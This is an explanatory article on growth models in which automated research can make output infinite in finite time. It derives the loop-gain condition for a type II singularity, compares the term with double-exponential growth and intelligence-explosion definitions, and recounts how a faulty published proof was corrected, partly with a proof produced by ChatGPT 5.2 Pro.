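# Type II singularities in growth models with automated research

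## What do these growth models contain?

A growth model is a small set of equations that describes how an economy's output changes over time. Economists have mostly built such models to reproduce what the richest countries have experienced for about 150 years, which is steady growth of around 2 per cent a year. The same equations can behave quite differently once machines take over enough of the work, and in particular enough of the research that produces new technology. On some paths output then grows faster and faster and becomes infinite at a finite date. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, named this a "Type II" growth explosion, and it also goes by the name of type II singularity. (In their type I case the growth rate rises without bound too, but output is finite at every date.)

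Trammell and Korinek (2020), in their survey of this literature, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, note that no real economy will produce an infinite amount of anything. They treat the infinite path as a benchmark that an economy might resemble until something like land or energy runs short. The important questions are how an economy could get onto such a path and what it would look like before such shortages limit growth. Following the answers requires three equations and a few terms.

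### Output, growth and the log scale

Output, written Y, is the total goods and services an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. The growth rate is the yearly change in output as a percentage of output, so an economy that goes from 100 to 102 grows by 2 per cent. In symbols, the growth rate is Ẏ/Y, where the dot means "change per unit of time". An economy that adds 2 units every year keeps growing, but its growth rate falls because 2 is a shrinking fraction of the total.

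The labour share is total wages divided by output. The rest goes to the owners of capital. For US businesses outside farming, the labour share was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That figure counts benefits as well as pay. The income of the self-employed is partly a wage and partly a return on what they own. To estimate the wage part, the statisticians assume that the self-employed earn the same hourly wage as employees in their sector.

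Long-run charts of output usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, or log scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from 2,000 to 4,000 is as tall as the step from 32,000 to 64,000, since both are doublings. Growth at a constant rate, which curves upward on an ordinary chart, is a straight line on a log scale, and a steeper line means faster growth. If the line bends upward, the growth rate is rising. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2015) plots US output per person this way from 1870 to 2014. Output per person rises nearly 17-fold, from around $3,000 to more than $50,000, and apart from the Great Depression it stays close to a straight line with a slope of 2 per cent a year.

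### Three equations

The first equation is the production function for goods:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

K is capital, such as machines, buildings and computers. L is labour. A is technology, the stock of useful ideas, which raises the output from a given amount of capital and labour. Economists call this form of the equation Cobb-Douglas. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and 1 per cent more capital raises output by roughly α per cent. Doubling the capital stock raises output by 26 per cent if α is one third, and by 87 per cent if α is 0.9.

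Doubling capital and labour doubles output, much as adding a second identical factory and workforce would. Doubling technology as well doubles output again. The second factory needs its own machines and workers, but both factories can use the same ideas at once, so the three inputs together have increasing returns. These increasing returns make accelerating growth possible.

The second equation describes how capital accumulates:

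K̇ = sY − δK

Each year the economy saves a share s of its output and turns it into new capital, while a share δ of existing capital wears out. By Jones's figures, total US capital is about three times annual output. If, for illustration, the economy saves 21 per cent of its output and 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year, new investment equals 7 per cent of the capital stock, and capital grows by 2 per cent. Aghion and colleagues assume s is constant, which Trammell and Korinek consider very roughly true of developed countries over the past century.

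Saving alone cannot sustain growth in this model, so lasting growth has to come from A. If technology and labour are constant and α is one third, doubling the capital stock doubles the yearly wear but raises saving by only 26 per cent. Eventually all saving goes into replacing worn-out capital, and the capital stock stops growing.

Hence the third equation, the ideas production function:

Ȧ = K^β A^φ S

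New technology depends on the capital that research uses (laboratory equipment, computers), on the ideas already in hand, and on human research effort S, which stays fixed. The exponent φ measures how far existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, as a better microscope does, and negative if researchers have already picked off the easy ones and that effect wins. It is below 1 throughout. Dividing both sides by A shows why that matters:

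Ȧ/A = K^β S / A^(1−φ)

Since 1−φ is positive, a larger stock of technology lowers its own growth rate. If β is zero and the number of researchers is constant, nothing offsets this effect, and the growth rate of technology falls towards zero even though technology keeps improving. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, growth in the number of researchers offsets the effect, and that growth ultimately comes from a growing population.

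With β above zero, capital can do the offsetting. Unlike the number of people, the capital stock grows as an economy gets richer. Better technology raises output, part of the extra output becomes capital, and the added capital produces more technology. The loop gain, a single number that combines α, β and φ, determines whether this loop fades out, keeps growth steady or makes it explode.

For simplicity, the whole capital stock appears in both the first and third equations, as if factories and laboratories shared every machine. Splitting it between them in fixed proportions would change only the constants. Population is also constant, though Aghion and colleagues remark that steady population growth would not alter their result. They also allow an exponent on A in the goods equation; here that exponent is 1.

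### Exponents as shares of tasks

A model that Joseph Zeira published in 1998 gives the exponents α and β a meaning. In Aghion and colleagues' version, producing output means carrying out a list of tasks. The formula raises the quantity of each task to a power that reflects the task's importance, then multiplies the results together. The powers add up to 1. Labour does every task that has not yet been automated. Once a task is automated, one unit of capital can do what one unit of labour did.

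Take ten equally important tasks, each with a power of 0.1. Machines do three of them and people do seven. With capital and labour spread evenly, each machine task gets K/3 and each human task gets L/7, which gives

Y = A (K/3)^0.3 (L/7)^0.7

Apart from a constant, that is the Cobb-Douglas function with α = 0.3. If machines take over a fourth task, the exponent on capital becomes 0.4. So α is the share of production tasks that machines do.

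The share weights tasks by importance rather than counting tasks or job titles, so one very valuable task can outweigh a dozen trivial ones. Automating a task raises output only if capital is plentiful enough, which in the example means that K/3 exceeds L/7.

The same reasoning makes β the share of research tasks that machines do. Aghion and colleagues list examples from their own working lives, such as analysing data, solving mathematical problems and ordering supplies, and from other fields, such as sequencing genomes. (Strictly, the human part of research should then carry an exponent of its own. With a fixed number of researchers and a fixed β it is only a constant, and S absorbs it.)

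### Complements and substitutes

The Cobb-Douglas form makes an assumption about how easily machines can substitute for people. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures this. When the price of one input falls by 1 per cent relative to another, buyers use ε per cent more of it relative to the other.

Left shoes and right shoes are the extreme case of complements, with an elasticity of substitution of zero, because nobody buys more left shoes per right shoe however cheap left shoes become. Factory-made and handmade goods are substitutes, with an elasticity above 1. Trammell and Korinek point out that people spent a larger share of their incomes on factory goods as the Industrial Revolution made them plentiful. By contrast, when one of two complementary inputs becomes abundant, its price falls so much that its owners receive a smaller share of total income.

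In a Cobb-Douglas production function, the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is exactly 1. If the ratio of machines to labour rises by 1 per cent, the price of machines relative to labour falls by 1 per cent, so the split of income between the two stays the same.

This assumption is convenient, but it probably overstates how easily machines can replace people. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a rewritten version of the survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023) interpret the evidence as showing that capital and labour are currently at least weak complements, with an elasticity of substitution no greater than 1. If the true elasticity is below 1, the three equations overstate what an economy can achieve by accumulating machines while people still do some of the tasks.

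### Why the wage equals the marginal product

The marginal product of labour is the extra output that one more unit of labour brings. In a competitive market the wage settles there. Suppose that an extra hour of work adds $30 to what a firm produces and the firm pays $20 for it. A rival can offer $25 and still gain, another can offer $28, and the bidding stops only at $30. Above $30, firms lose money on the last hour and cut back. For the Cobb-Douglas function the marginal product has a simple form:

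wage = (1−α) Y/L

The wage is a fixed fraction, 1−α, of output per worker, so the labour share of income is also 1−α. The automation exponent α therefore also determines how income is divided. If machines do 40 per cent of the tasks, weighted by importance, their owners receive 40 per cent of output and workers receive 60 per cent.

Real employers can often pay less than this, and real people can be out of work, whereas everyone has a job in the basic models. Trammell and Korinek suggest interpreting a wage collapse in a model as widespread unemployment, since many people would not work for so little.

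### The two regularities that explosive growth would break

In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed six "stylized facts" about growth in the twentieth century. As restated by Jones and Romer (2010), they include sustained growth in output per worker, a stable ratio of capital to output, and stable shares of income for capital and labour. Trammell and Korinek reduce these to two: output per person grows at a roughly constant rate, and labour receives a roughly constant share of income.

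Taken at face value, Zeira's model conflicts with both. Over the long run capital grows in step with output, so with a constant workforce the growth rate of output equals the growth rate of technology divided by 1−α. If technology improves by 1.33 per cent a year, output grows by 2 per cent when α is one third and by 2.7 per cent when α is one half. Automation raises α, so two centuries of it should have increased both the growth rate and capital's share. One possible explanation, which Aghion and colleagues take from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that people invent new tasks for labour about as fast as machines take over old ones, which keeps α constant.

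The first regularity has held up well. According to Jones's figures, US output per person grew by an average of 1.76 per cent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 per cent from 1929 to 2007. But this regularity is recent. In Western Europe and the United States together, output per person grew by an average of only 0.15 per cent a year between 1500 and 1820, so the growth rate has risen a great deal at least once.

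The second regularity has held less well. The US labour share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to a Federal Reserve speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). By mid-2026 it was 52.8 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The labour share index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell by another 0.7 per cent in the third quarter, which implies a share of about 52.4 per cent. Yet output per hour has grown by 2.1 per cent a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947, so the labour share can fall without any acceleration in growth.

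In theory, labour's share can also stay constant however fast output grows, because the three equations keep it at 1−α when α is fixed. The share falls if machines take over more tasks, or if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises above 1. Trammell and Korinek set aside a similar case of rapid growth with a constant share because it depends so heavily on an elasticity of exactly 1.

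### Notation

Papers in this field use different notation. Aghion and colleagues' chapter uses β for the automated share of goods tasks in one place and of research tasks in another. Trammell and Korinek use A for technology that makes capital more effective and B for technology that makes labour more effective. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses β for how strongly existing ideas hold back new ones, so its 1−β corresponds to φ here. It uses γ for how quickly automated researchers move from improving AI to other work. From here on, each letter has one meaning, whatever the original paper used.

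| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | output |
| K, L | capital, labour |
| A | technology, the stock of useful ideas |
| S | human research effort, held constant |
| s, δ | share of output saved; share of capital that wears out each year |
| α | exponent on capital in goods production; share of production tasks machines do |
| β | exponent on capital in research; share of research tasks machines do |
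| φ | effect of existing ideas on finding new ones; below 1 |
| γ | loop gain, which combines α, β and φ |
| ε | elasticity of substitution; below 1 complements, above 1 substitutes |

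## Is a type II singularity the same thing as finite-time blow-up?

Yes, a type II singularity is a growth path on which output blows up in finite time, meaning that it becomes infinite at a finite date. In a type I singularity, growth accelerates forever but output never becomes infinite.

The growth rate has to rise without bound on a type II path too. If it had a ceiling, output could multiply by at most some fixed factor each year, and a finite number of such multiplications leaves output finite. (As Aghion and colleagues word it, type I growth rates also "remain finite at any point in time", so a path whose growth rate becomes infinite at some date while output stays finite fits neither definition. Here it counts as type I, because its output is finite at every date.)

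Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, treats the two terms as synonyms. The note gives a new proof, written by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, of the condition for a type II path in the chapter's model, after Philip Trammell found an error in the original. Its subtitle is *A Condition for Finite-Time Blow-Up*, and the text uses "explosive growth" and "the singularity case" interchangeably.

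Geometers use "type I" and "type II" differently, which may explain some of the confusion. Ricci flow is an equation that changes the shape of a curved space over time, and the curvature can become infinite at a finite time T. Buzano and Di Matteo (2026), in *A Local Singularity Analysis for the Ricci Flow*, credit Richard Hamilton with classifying these singularities by how fast the curvature grows. In type I it grows at most in proportion to 1/(T − t), and in type II it grows faster. Both are finite-time blow-ups, so a geometer who hears of type I growth could wrongly expect it to blow up in finite time.

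### Three equations side by side

Three example paths for technology, A, all start at A = 1 with an initial growth rate of 2 per cent a year. Capital and labour stay fixed, so output is proportional to A.

On the first path the growth rate never changes:

Ȧ/A = 0.02, so A = e^(0.02t)

After 100 years technology stands at 7.4 times its starting level.

On the second path the growth rate itself grows by 2 per cent a year:

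Ȧ/A = 0.02 e^(0.02t), so A = exp(e^(0.02t) − 1)

This is a type I singularity. The growth rate doubles about every 35 years and eventually exceeds any fixed level, but A is finite at every date. This is usually called double-exponential growth, because the exponent itself grows exponentially.

On the third path the growth rate depends on how good technology already is:

Ȧ = 0.02 A^1.5, or Ȧ/A = 0.02 √A

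Here a fourfold improvement in technology doubles its growth rate. The equation is easier to solve than it looks, because 1/√A falls by exactly 0.01 a year. It starts at 1, so it reaches zero after 100 years, and at that moment A is infinite:

A = (1 − t/100)^(−2)

This is a type II singularity, with blow-up at year T = 100. The growth is also hyperbolic, since A is proportional to 1/(T − t)². The growth rate is 200 per cent divided by the number of years left, so it is 4 per cent with 50 years to go and 20 per cent with 10.

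| Year | Type I: A | Type I: growth rate | Type II: A | Type II: growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 | 2% |
| 50 | 5.6 | 5.4% | 4 | 4% |
| 90 | 156 | 12% | 100 | 20% |
| 99 | 514 | 14.5% | 10,000 | 200% |
| 100 | 595 | 14.8% | no value | no value |

For most of the century the type I path is ahead. Its growth rate starts out rising twice as fast, by 2 per cent of itself a year against 1 per cent. The type II growth rate catches up around year 80, but the level of technology on the type II path stays behind until year 94. Then, between years 94 and 99, it rises from 278 to 10,000. Someone who compared the two economies in year 50, or even in year 90, and picked the more advanced one as the likelier to blow up would pick wrongly. (Whether real data could do better is a harder problem, which comes later.)

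The two accelerating paths resemble each other for so long because growth speeds up as technology improves on both. The type I growth rate can be rewritten as 0.02 (1 + ln A), where ln is the natural logarithm. Once A is large, this logarithm rises much more slowly than the square root in the type II formula. When A is 100, growth is 11 per cent under type I and 20 per cent under type II. When A is 10,000, the rates are 20 per cent and 200 per cent.

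The two paths also differ in how long each fourfold rise in technology takes. On the type II path, the first takes 50 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 100 years. On the type I path, the first four take about 43, 23, 16 and 12 years. These times shrink roughly in line with the series 50, 50/2, 50/3, 50/4 and so on, whose sum grows without limit. The type I economy therefore completes only a finite number of fourfold rises in any finite time.

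The exponent 1.5 is nothing special. Aghion and colleagues solve the general equation and find a blow-up date whenever the exponent on A exceeds 1. The time to blow-up is

T = 1 / ((exponent − 1) × starting growth rate)

If growth starts at 2 per cent a year, blow-up occurs in year 50 with an exponent of 2 and in year 500 with an exponent of 1.1. Halving the starting growth rate doubles these times. A type II singularity therefore need not happen soon, and a type I economy could be far richer for centuries before a slow type II economy overtook it.

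The type I path also has a simple economic origin. Suppose machines can do every production task, including making more machines, so that α = 1 and output is Y = AK. If technology improves at a steady rate g, output grows at

Ẏ/Y = g + sA − δ

As A grows exponentially, so does sA, the new capital that each unit of existing capital produces in a year. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in year one and triple them in year two. If g and δ are both 2 per cent and sA starts at 2 per cent, output follows exactly the type I curve in the table. Technology in this economy grows at a constant rate. Type II singularities usually arise when that rate increases, and automated research is the standard way to make it increase.

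### Three dates that people call "the singularity"

Predictions of "the singularity" often include a year. Aghion and colleagues point out that writers differ on whether that year marks the start of a new growth regime or an actual blow-up. It could refer to at least three dates: when automation passes some threshold, when growth becomes very fast, or the blow-up date T.

The start of a type II path and its blow-up date can be far apart. If automation puts an economy on the type II path from the table in year 0, growth is still 2 per cent that year and the blow-up is 100 years away. Two people who agree on every equation could therefore date the singularity a century apart, if one means the start of the path and the other means the blow-up.

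Growth on the type II path reaches 10 per cent in year 80, 20 per cent in year 90 and 100 per cent in year 98. Any reasonable threshold for "very fast" growth therefore gives a date fairly close to T. Growth on the type I path also reaches 10 per cent around year 80, but it reaches 20 per cent only in year 115 and 100 per cent only in year 196. The type I path has no natural date for the singularity, so the date depends on what growth rate the forecaster counts as fast.

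No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equations must stop describing the economy by T. A type I model implies no such date. It may well fail too, but only because of something outside its equations, such as an energy shortage.

The gap between the first date and the third can also be short. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) distinguishes a "weak" singularity, when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a "strong" one, when machine intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. Kendiukhov's example measures machine intelligence by processor performance, and assumes that it doubles every 18 months and that humans start 100 times ahead. Machines catch up after about 10 years. They then design their successors, the exponent rises from 1 to 2, and the blow-up follows about 2 years later. Processor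 performance is a crude measure of intelligence, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, but the second stage is short because growth was already about 46 per cent a year when the exponent rose, so the formula for T gives 1/0.46, or roughly 2.2 years.

The date of a type I event is easily mistaken for the date of a type II singularity. For example, Aghion and colleagues read the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge as predicting a type II explosion and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as predicting a type I event around 2045.

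The evidence for the first reading is fairly thin. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) uses the word for a threshold, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and says he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expects intelligent machines to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". Intervals shrink on both type I and type II paths, however, and Vinge does not specify how quickly they shrink, which is what distinguishes the two. He writes of an "exponential runaway" but never mentions infinite output.

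Kurzweil is a much clearer case, since he worked through the mathematics in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He shows that knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date if its growth follows a power law with an exponent above 1. He then rejects that model for the real world, because matter and energy seem to be finite, which makes infinite knowledge hard for him to imagine, and because he thinks past trends fit a double exponential. The equation he prefers adds a term of the form W log W, where W is knowledge. Apart from constants, this is the type I equation above, with its growth rate of 1 + ln A.

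Kurzweil repeated the point in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), explaining that his metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outsider can hardly see, and that nothing is infinite there. In an email that Washington Monthly printed, he noted that a double-exponential trend does not reach a mathematical singularity. So the best-known book with "singularity" in its title does not predict a mathematical singularity, and its date of 2045 refers to the second kind, when change becomes very fast.

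### Other names for the same things, and similar names for different things

Some economists avoid the word "singularity". Trammell and Korinek kept the labels type I and type II in their original survey and described type II explosions as "the literal mathematical singularities", but they otherwise avoided the word because the literature uses it in several ways. In the 2025 revision of their rewritten survey, they call the standard type I case "double-exponential" and the type II case "hyperbolic". These terms are harder to misread than numbered types because they describe the shape of a curve.

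They also use the looser term "superexponential", which means only that the growth rate is rising. That is true of both types, but also of an economy whose growth climbs from 2 to 5 per cent and stays there, which is not an explosion. Their phrase "software-only singularity" describes a cause, the automation of research and development alone, and does not specify whether anything becomes infinite.

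Other terms describe AI systems rather than the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an "intelligence explosion" as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. The paper distinguishes this from "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to speed up capabilities progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power for training.

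The condition they derive for self-sustaining acceleration in technology is that 1 per cent more technology raises the yearly flow of new technology by more than 1 per cent. The type II path above meets it with a constant 1.5 per cent. The type I path also meets it, with a figure that starts at 2 per cent, falls to about 1.2 per cent when A is 100, and keeps falling towards 1 per cent without reaching it. An economy or an AI system can therefore meet this condition for ever without blowing up. It can also meet the condition for a while and then stop meeting it if some input becomes a bottleneck, as Cunningham and colleagues stress.

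| Term | What it refers to | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-time blow-up (of output) | output becomes infinite at a finite date | II |
| Hyperbolic growth | growth in proportion to a power of 1/(T − t) | II |
| Double-exponential growth | the growth rate itself grows exponentially | I |
| Superexponential growth | the growth rate rises | I, II or neither |
| Software-only singularity | a surge that comes from automated research alone | depends on the model |
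| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI capabilities speed up without more outside inputs | says nothing definite about output |
| Intelligence explosion (Cunningham and colleagues), strong singularity (Kendiukhov) | AI capabilities become infinite at a finite date | a blow-up of capabilities |
| Weak singularity (Kendiukhov) | machines exceed human intelligence | a threshold |

The difference between capabilities and output matters most for "intelligence explosion", because that definition describes a finite-time blow-up in capabilities rather than output. Aghion and colleagues divide all tasks into cognitive and physical ones. An AI system improves its own performance at cognitive tasks. Because the equation for this improvement has an exponent above 1, performance becomes infinite at a finite date. If the economy could do without physical tasks, output would become infinite too. But physical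 tasks are essential because goods have to be made and moved, so the direct effect on output may be modest.

A superintelligent system might also raise output indirectly, by finding ways to increase productivity at physical tasks. Output would then blow up along with intelligence, unless the laws of physics limit that productivity. Kendiukhov leaves this step out, taking it as obvious that near-infinite intelligence would transform the economy, however the two are linked. That may be right, but a transformed economy can still have finite output.

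Output can also become infinite without an intelligence explosion happening first. In the chapter's main example of a type II path, capital and technology keep raising each other, but no machine improves its own intelligence, and people still do some of the tasks in both production and research.

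## How does automating research make output infinite in finite time?

Once machines do some of the research, a feedback loop forms in which better technology raises output, higher output adds capital, and more capital improves technology. Output can become infinite in finite time only if each pass around the loop enlarges the initial gain.

Diminishing returns can weaken the feedback between output and research. While people still do some production tasks, 1 per cent more capital raises output by less than 1 per cent. If ideas are getting harder to find, each new one takes more research than the last.

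Trammell and Korinek give a quick test of which effect is stronger. Suppose α, β and φ all equal one half, and capital has been growing at 2 per cent a year for a long time. Technology can grow steadily only if K^β grows as fast as A^(1−φ), so here technology also grows at 2 per cent. Output then grows at 3 per cent, with 2 points from technology and 1 point from capital (half of capital's growth rate). But capital comes from saved output, so its growth rate rises towards 3 per cent, and at that rate the same calculation gives output growth of 4.5 per cent.

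Now let α and β be one third and φ zero. If capital grows at 2 per cent, technology grows at 0.67 per cent and output at only 1.33 per cent. Capital growth then slows to match output growth, and all three rates fall towards zero.

In general, output grows α + β/(1−φ) times as fast as capital. This multiple exceeds 1 exactly when the loop gain, β / ((1−α)(1−φ)), exceeds 1. This gives an intuition for blow-up but doesn't prove it, because the growth rate also keeps rising on a type I path, where output stays finite at any finite time.

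### From full automation to partial automation

Aghion and colleagues consider two extreme cases before giving the general condition. In one, machines do every production task (α = 1) and technology improves at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. This is the economy of self-copying robots from the previous section, and it produces a type I explosion.

This result does not require steady outside progress, as Trammell pointed out in a 2023 review of Aghion and colleagues for The Unjournal. Suppose instead that a fixed number of people do all the research, so that the growth rate of technology falls towards zero. Technology still rises without limit, and each machine still builds sA new machines a year, so the growth rate of output also rises without limit, though perhaps very slowly. If φ is −2, technology grows roughly with the cube root of time, and an economy that reached some high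 growth rate after 50 years would reach twice that rate after about 400.

In the other extreme case, machines do all the research (β = 1) and goods require only labour and technology (α = 0). Leaving out constants and depreciation, the equations are:

Y = AL, K̇ = sAL, Ȧ = K A^φ

If capital simply kept pace with technology, A could stand in for K, and the last equation would become Ȧ = A^(1+φ). The previous section's rule then gives a blow-up date whenever φ is above zero. Capital does not quite keep pace, however, because the economy has to save output before it can use it as capital. The chapter gets round this by multiplying the two growth rates together, which makes K cancel:

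(Ȧ/A) × (K̇/K) = sL A^φ

Technology eventually grows faster than capital here, so the square of its growth rate exceeds this product, and its growth rate rises at least as fast as A^(φ/2). That power rises more slowly than A^φ, but any positive power of A is enough for a blow-up. Fully automated research therefore produces a type II singularity if φ is above zero, even though people are still essential to making goods. If φ is zero, growth settles at a constant rate, and if φ is negative, it fades.

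The general case lies between these two, with α and β both below 1. Aghion and colleagues state that a type II singularity occurs if the loop gain exceeds 1. This needs the Cobb-Douglas form. (If tasks are complements, partial automation is not enough.)

### Deriving the loop gain

The proof that Jones posted in 2026 starts from the equations for capital and technology. Without depreciation, they are:

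K̇ = s L^(1−α) A K^α

Ȧ = S K^β A^φ

Each variable appears in the equation for its own growth, which makes the pair hard to solve. The trick is to measure capital and technology on different scales:

k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ)

Since α and φ are both below 1, k becomes infinite exactly when K does, and a exactly when A does. By the chain rule, k changes at the rate (1−α) K^(−α) K̇. The factor K^(−α) cancels the K^α in the capital equation. The same thing happens with A^(−φ) in the technology equation, which leaves:

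k̇ = (1−α) s L^(1−α) A

ȧ = (1−φ) S K^β

It remains to write A and K in terms of a and k. A is a^(1/(1−φ)), and K is k^(1/(1−α)). With c₁ and c₂ standing for the constants, the system becomes:

k̇ = c₁ aⁿ, where n = 1/(1−φ)

ȧ = c₂ k^m, where m = β/(1−α)

Each variable now affects its own growth only through the other. The loop gain γ is the product of the two exponents, mn.

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

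dk/da = (c₁/c₂) aⁿ / k^m

Multiplying through by k^m and integrating both sides shows that k^(m+1) is eventually proportional to a^(n+1). (Jones's posted proof reaches the same relation by differentiating the equation for ȧ a second time.) Putting this value of k back into the equation for ȧ gives an equation in a alone:

ȧ ≈ C a^η, where η = m(n+1)/(m+1)

This equation has the same form as the one solved in the previous section. Its solution becomes infinite in finite time if η > 1, which means m(n+1) > m+1. Subtracting m from both sides gives mn > 1, or γ > 1.

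If γ is 1, η is also 1, and a grows exponentially. Capital, technology and output settle at constant growth rates, without population growth. If γ is below 1, a grows only as a power of time. Output still rises without limit, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

The two factors in γ measure how strongly technology and capital raise each other. A lasting 1 per cent improvement in technology raises output and then capital by 1 per cent. The extra capital raises output by a further α per cent, which adds α per cent to capital, and so on, so capital eventually rises by 1 + α + α² + … = 1/(1−α) per cent. In research, a lasting 1 per cent rise in capital eventually raises technology by β/(1−φ) per cent. A 1 per cent improvement in technology therefore leads, through capital, to a further improvement of γ per cent. If γ is one half, the successive gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add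 up to 2 per cent. If γ is 2, the gains are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and their sum grows without limit.

### Why depreciation does not prevent the blow-up

Depreciation adds a negative term to the equation for k:

k̇ = c₁ aⁿ − (1−α)δk

Machines wear out at a fixed percentage a year, so what matters is how that percentage compares with growth.

Suppose first that technology grows slowly compared with the rate of wear. Nearly all saving then goes into replacing worn-out machines, and k stays close to the level that saving can maintain, which is proportional to aⁿ. Substituting this level into the equation for ȧ makes ȧ proportional to a^(mn), or a^γ. With γ above 1, the growth rate of technology rises as technology improves, so growth cannot stay slow.

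Once growth is fast, depreciation hardly matters. If new investment equals 60 per cent of the capital stock each year and 5 per cent wears out, capital still grows by 55 per cent. The growth rate before depreciation rises without limit, while the depreciation rate δ stays at 5 per cent. Depreciation can delay the blow-up, perhaps by a long time in an economy that starts with little capital, but the threshold is still γ = 1. Jones makes the second half of this argument in a remark that the term in aⁿ outweighs the term in k for large enough a.

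### A worked case

Aghion and colleagues use α = β = φ = 1/2 as their example of a singularity in which people still do half the work. With these values, the loop gain is 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 2.

To find the shape of the path near the blow-up date T, suppose that capital grows as (T − t)^(−p) and technology as (T − t)^(−q). Differentiating such a power makes its exponent one larger in size, so K̇ behaves like (T − t)^(−(p+1)). The two sides of each equation must have the same exponent, or one side would outgrow the other as t approaches T. For capital, K̇ is proportional to A K^(1/2), and for technology, Ȧ is proportional to K^(1/2) A^(1/2), so:

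p + 1 = q + p/2

q + 1 = p/2 + q/2

The second equation gives q = p − 2. Putting that into the first gives p = 6, and therefore q = 4. Output is proportional to A K^(1/2), so its exponent is 4 + 3 = 7:

K ∝ (T − t)^(−6), A ∝ (T − t)^(−4), Y ∝ (T − t)^(−7)

Each time the number of years left before the blow-up date halves, technology grows 16-fold, capital 64-fold and output 128-fold. The growth rate of output is 700 per cent divided by the number of years left, which is 7 per cent with a century to go and 70 per cent with a decade. An economy already on this path and growing at 2 per cent would be 350 years from blow-up.

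Output outgrows capital on this path because saving takes time. The ratio of capital to output is s(T − t)/6. If the economy saves 21 per cent of its output, the ratio is 3.5 at 100 years before T, which is not far from the US figure, and 0.35 at 10 years before T. The path therefore has neither steady growth nor a stable ratio of capital to output, which is one of Kaldor's regularities.

In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek derive the condition for hyperbolic growth by treating capital as proportional to output. This shortcut gives the right threshold but overstates how sharply growth accelerates near T. In the worked case, the growth rate of technology rises with A^(1/4), but the shortcut would make it rise with A^(1/2).

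Matching exponents also works for other values of α, β and φ. The general solution is:

p = (2−φ)/D and q = (1−α+β)/D, where D = β − (1−α)(1−φ)

The exponent for output is p + 1. D is positive exactly when γ exceeds 1, so this derivation gives the same threshold as the other.

| α | β | φ | γ | What happens to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.5 | growth fades |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | constant growth rate |
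| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | blows up as (T − t)^(−4) |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | blows up as (T − t)^(−7) |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −2 | 1.67 | blows up as (T − t)^(−21) |

The loop gain settles whether there is a blow-up, but not how soon. The two economies with γ = 2 have different exponents. At a growth rate of 2 per cent, the one with fully automated research would be 200 years from its blow-up date and the half-automated one 350. The last economy in the table would be 1,050 years away. As γ falls towards 1, D approaches zero and the exponent grows without limit, so an economy only just past the threshold can be extremely far from T. (These dates assume no depreciation and no further automation, and an economy that has already settled onto its final path.)

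### How the proof was corrected

Aghion and colleagues published the right condition in 2019, but their proof was faulty. They tried to extend the method from the case of fully automated research. They multiplied the growth rates of capital (K) and technology (A), assumed that technology was growing faster, and replaced terms in K with terms in A until only A was left. They concluded that the growth rate of technology rises at least as fast as A^((γ−1)/2). They wrote that the same argument works with K in place of A if capital grows faster.

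Trammell found that the last step of the published proof fails, and Jones's annotated copy of the chapter now marks it "This last step is wrong". The worked case shows that the bound is too strong. In that case, γ is 2 and capital grows faster than technology, so the bound requires the growth rate of capital to rise at least as fast as K^(1/2). The economy still blows up in finite time, but the growth rate of capital is 6/(T − t), which rises only as K^(1/6).

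This was one of several mistakes in the chapter by Aghion and colleagues. In a review of the chapter, Trammell reports five that came to light while the review was being written and five already corrected on an author's website, and judges that none of them overturns the chapter's central conclusions. Aghion and colleagues replied that they agreed with all the reviewers' points.

Trammell also supplied a replacement proof, a version of which appears in an appendix to Trammell and Korinek. It derives the conditions under which the two growth rates rise. Without depreciation, capital's growth rate is proportional to A/K^(1−α), so it rises when technology grows more than 1−α times as fast as capital. Technology's growth rate is proportional to K^β/A^(1−φ), so it rises when capital grows more than (1−φ)/β times as fast as technology. In the worked case, both rates rise if capital grows between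 one and two times as fast as technology, and on the path to blow-up it grows 1.5 times as fast.

There is room between the two limits only if γ exceeds 1. The rest of the proof uses the same inequalities to show that technology must grow at least hyperbolically. (The appendix has both growth rates rising at every date, which is slightly too strong. An economy that starts with very little capital first goes through a catch-up phase, in which capital's growth rate falls. The result holds once that phase is over.)

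Jones was glad to learn that the correct proof was not trivial, but suspected that a cleaner one existed. Jones had long thought the problem would be a good test for AI models, and gave it to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro on 13 December 2025. The prompt defined γ and stated that a singularity occurs when γ exceeds 1, which left the model to find an argument. It came up with the change of variables from K and A to k and a. "I wish I'd come up with this myself back in 2017!" Jones wrote when posting the answer in January 2026.

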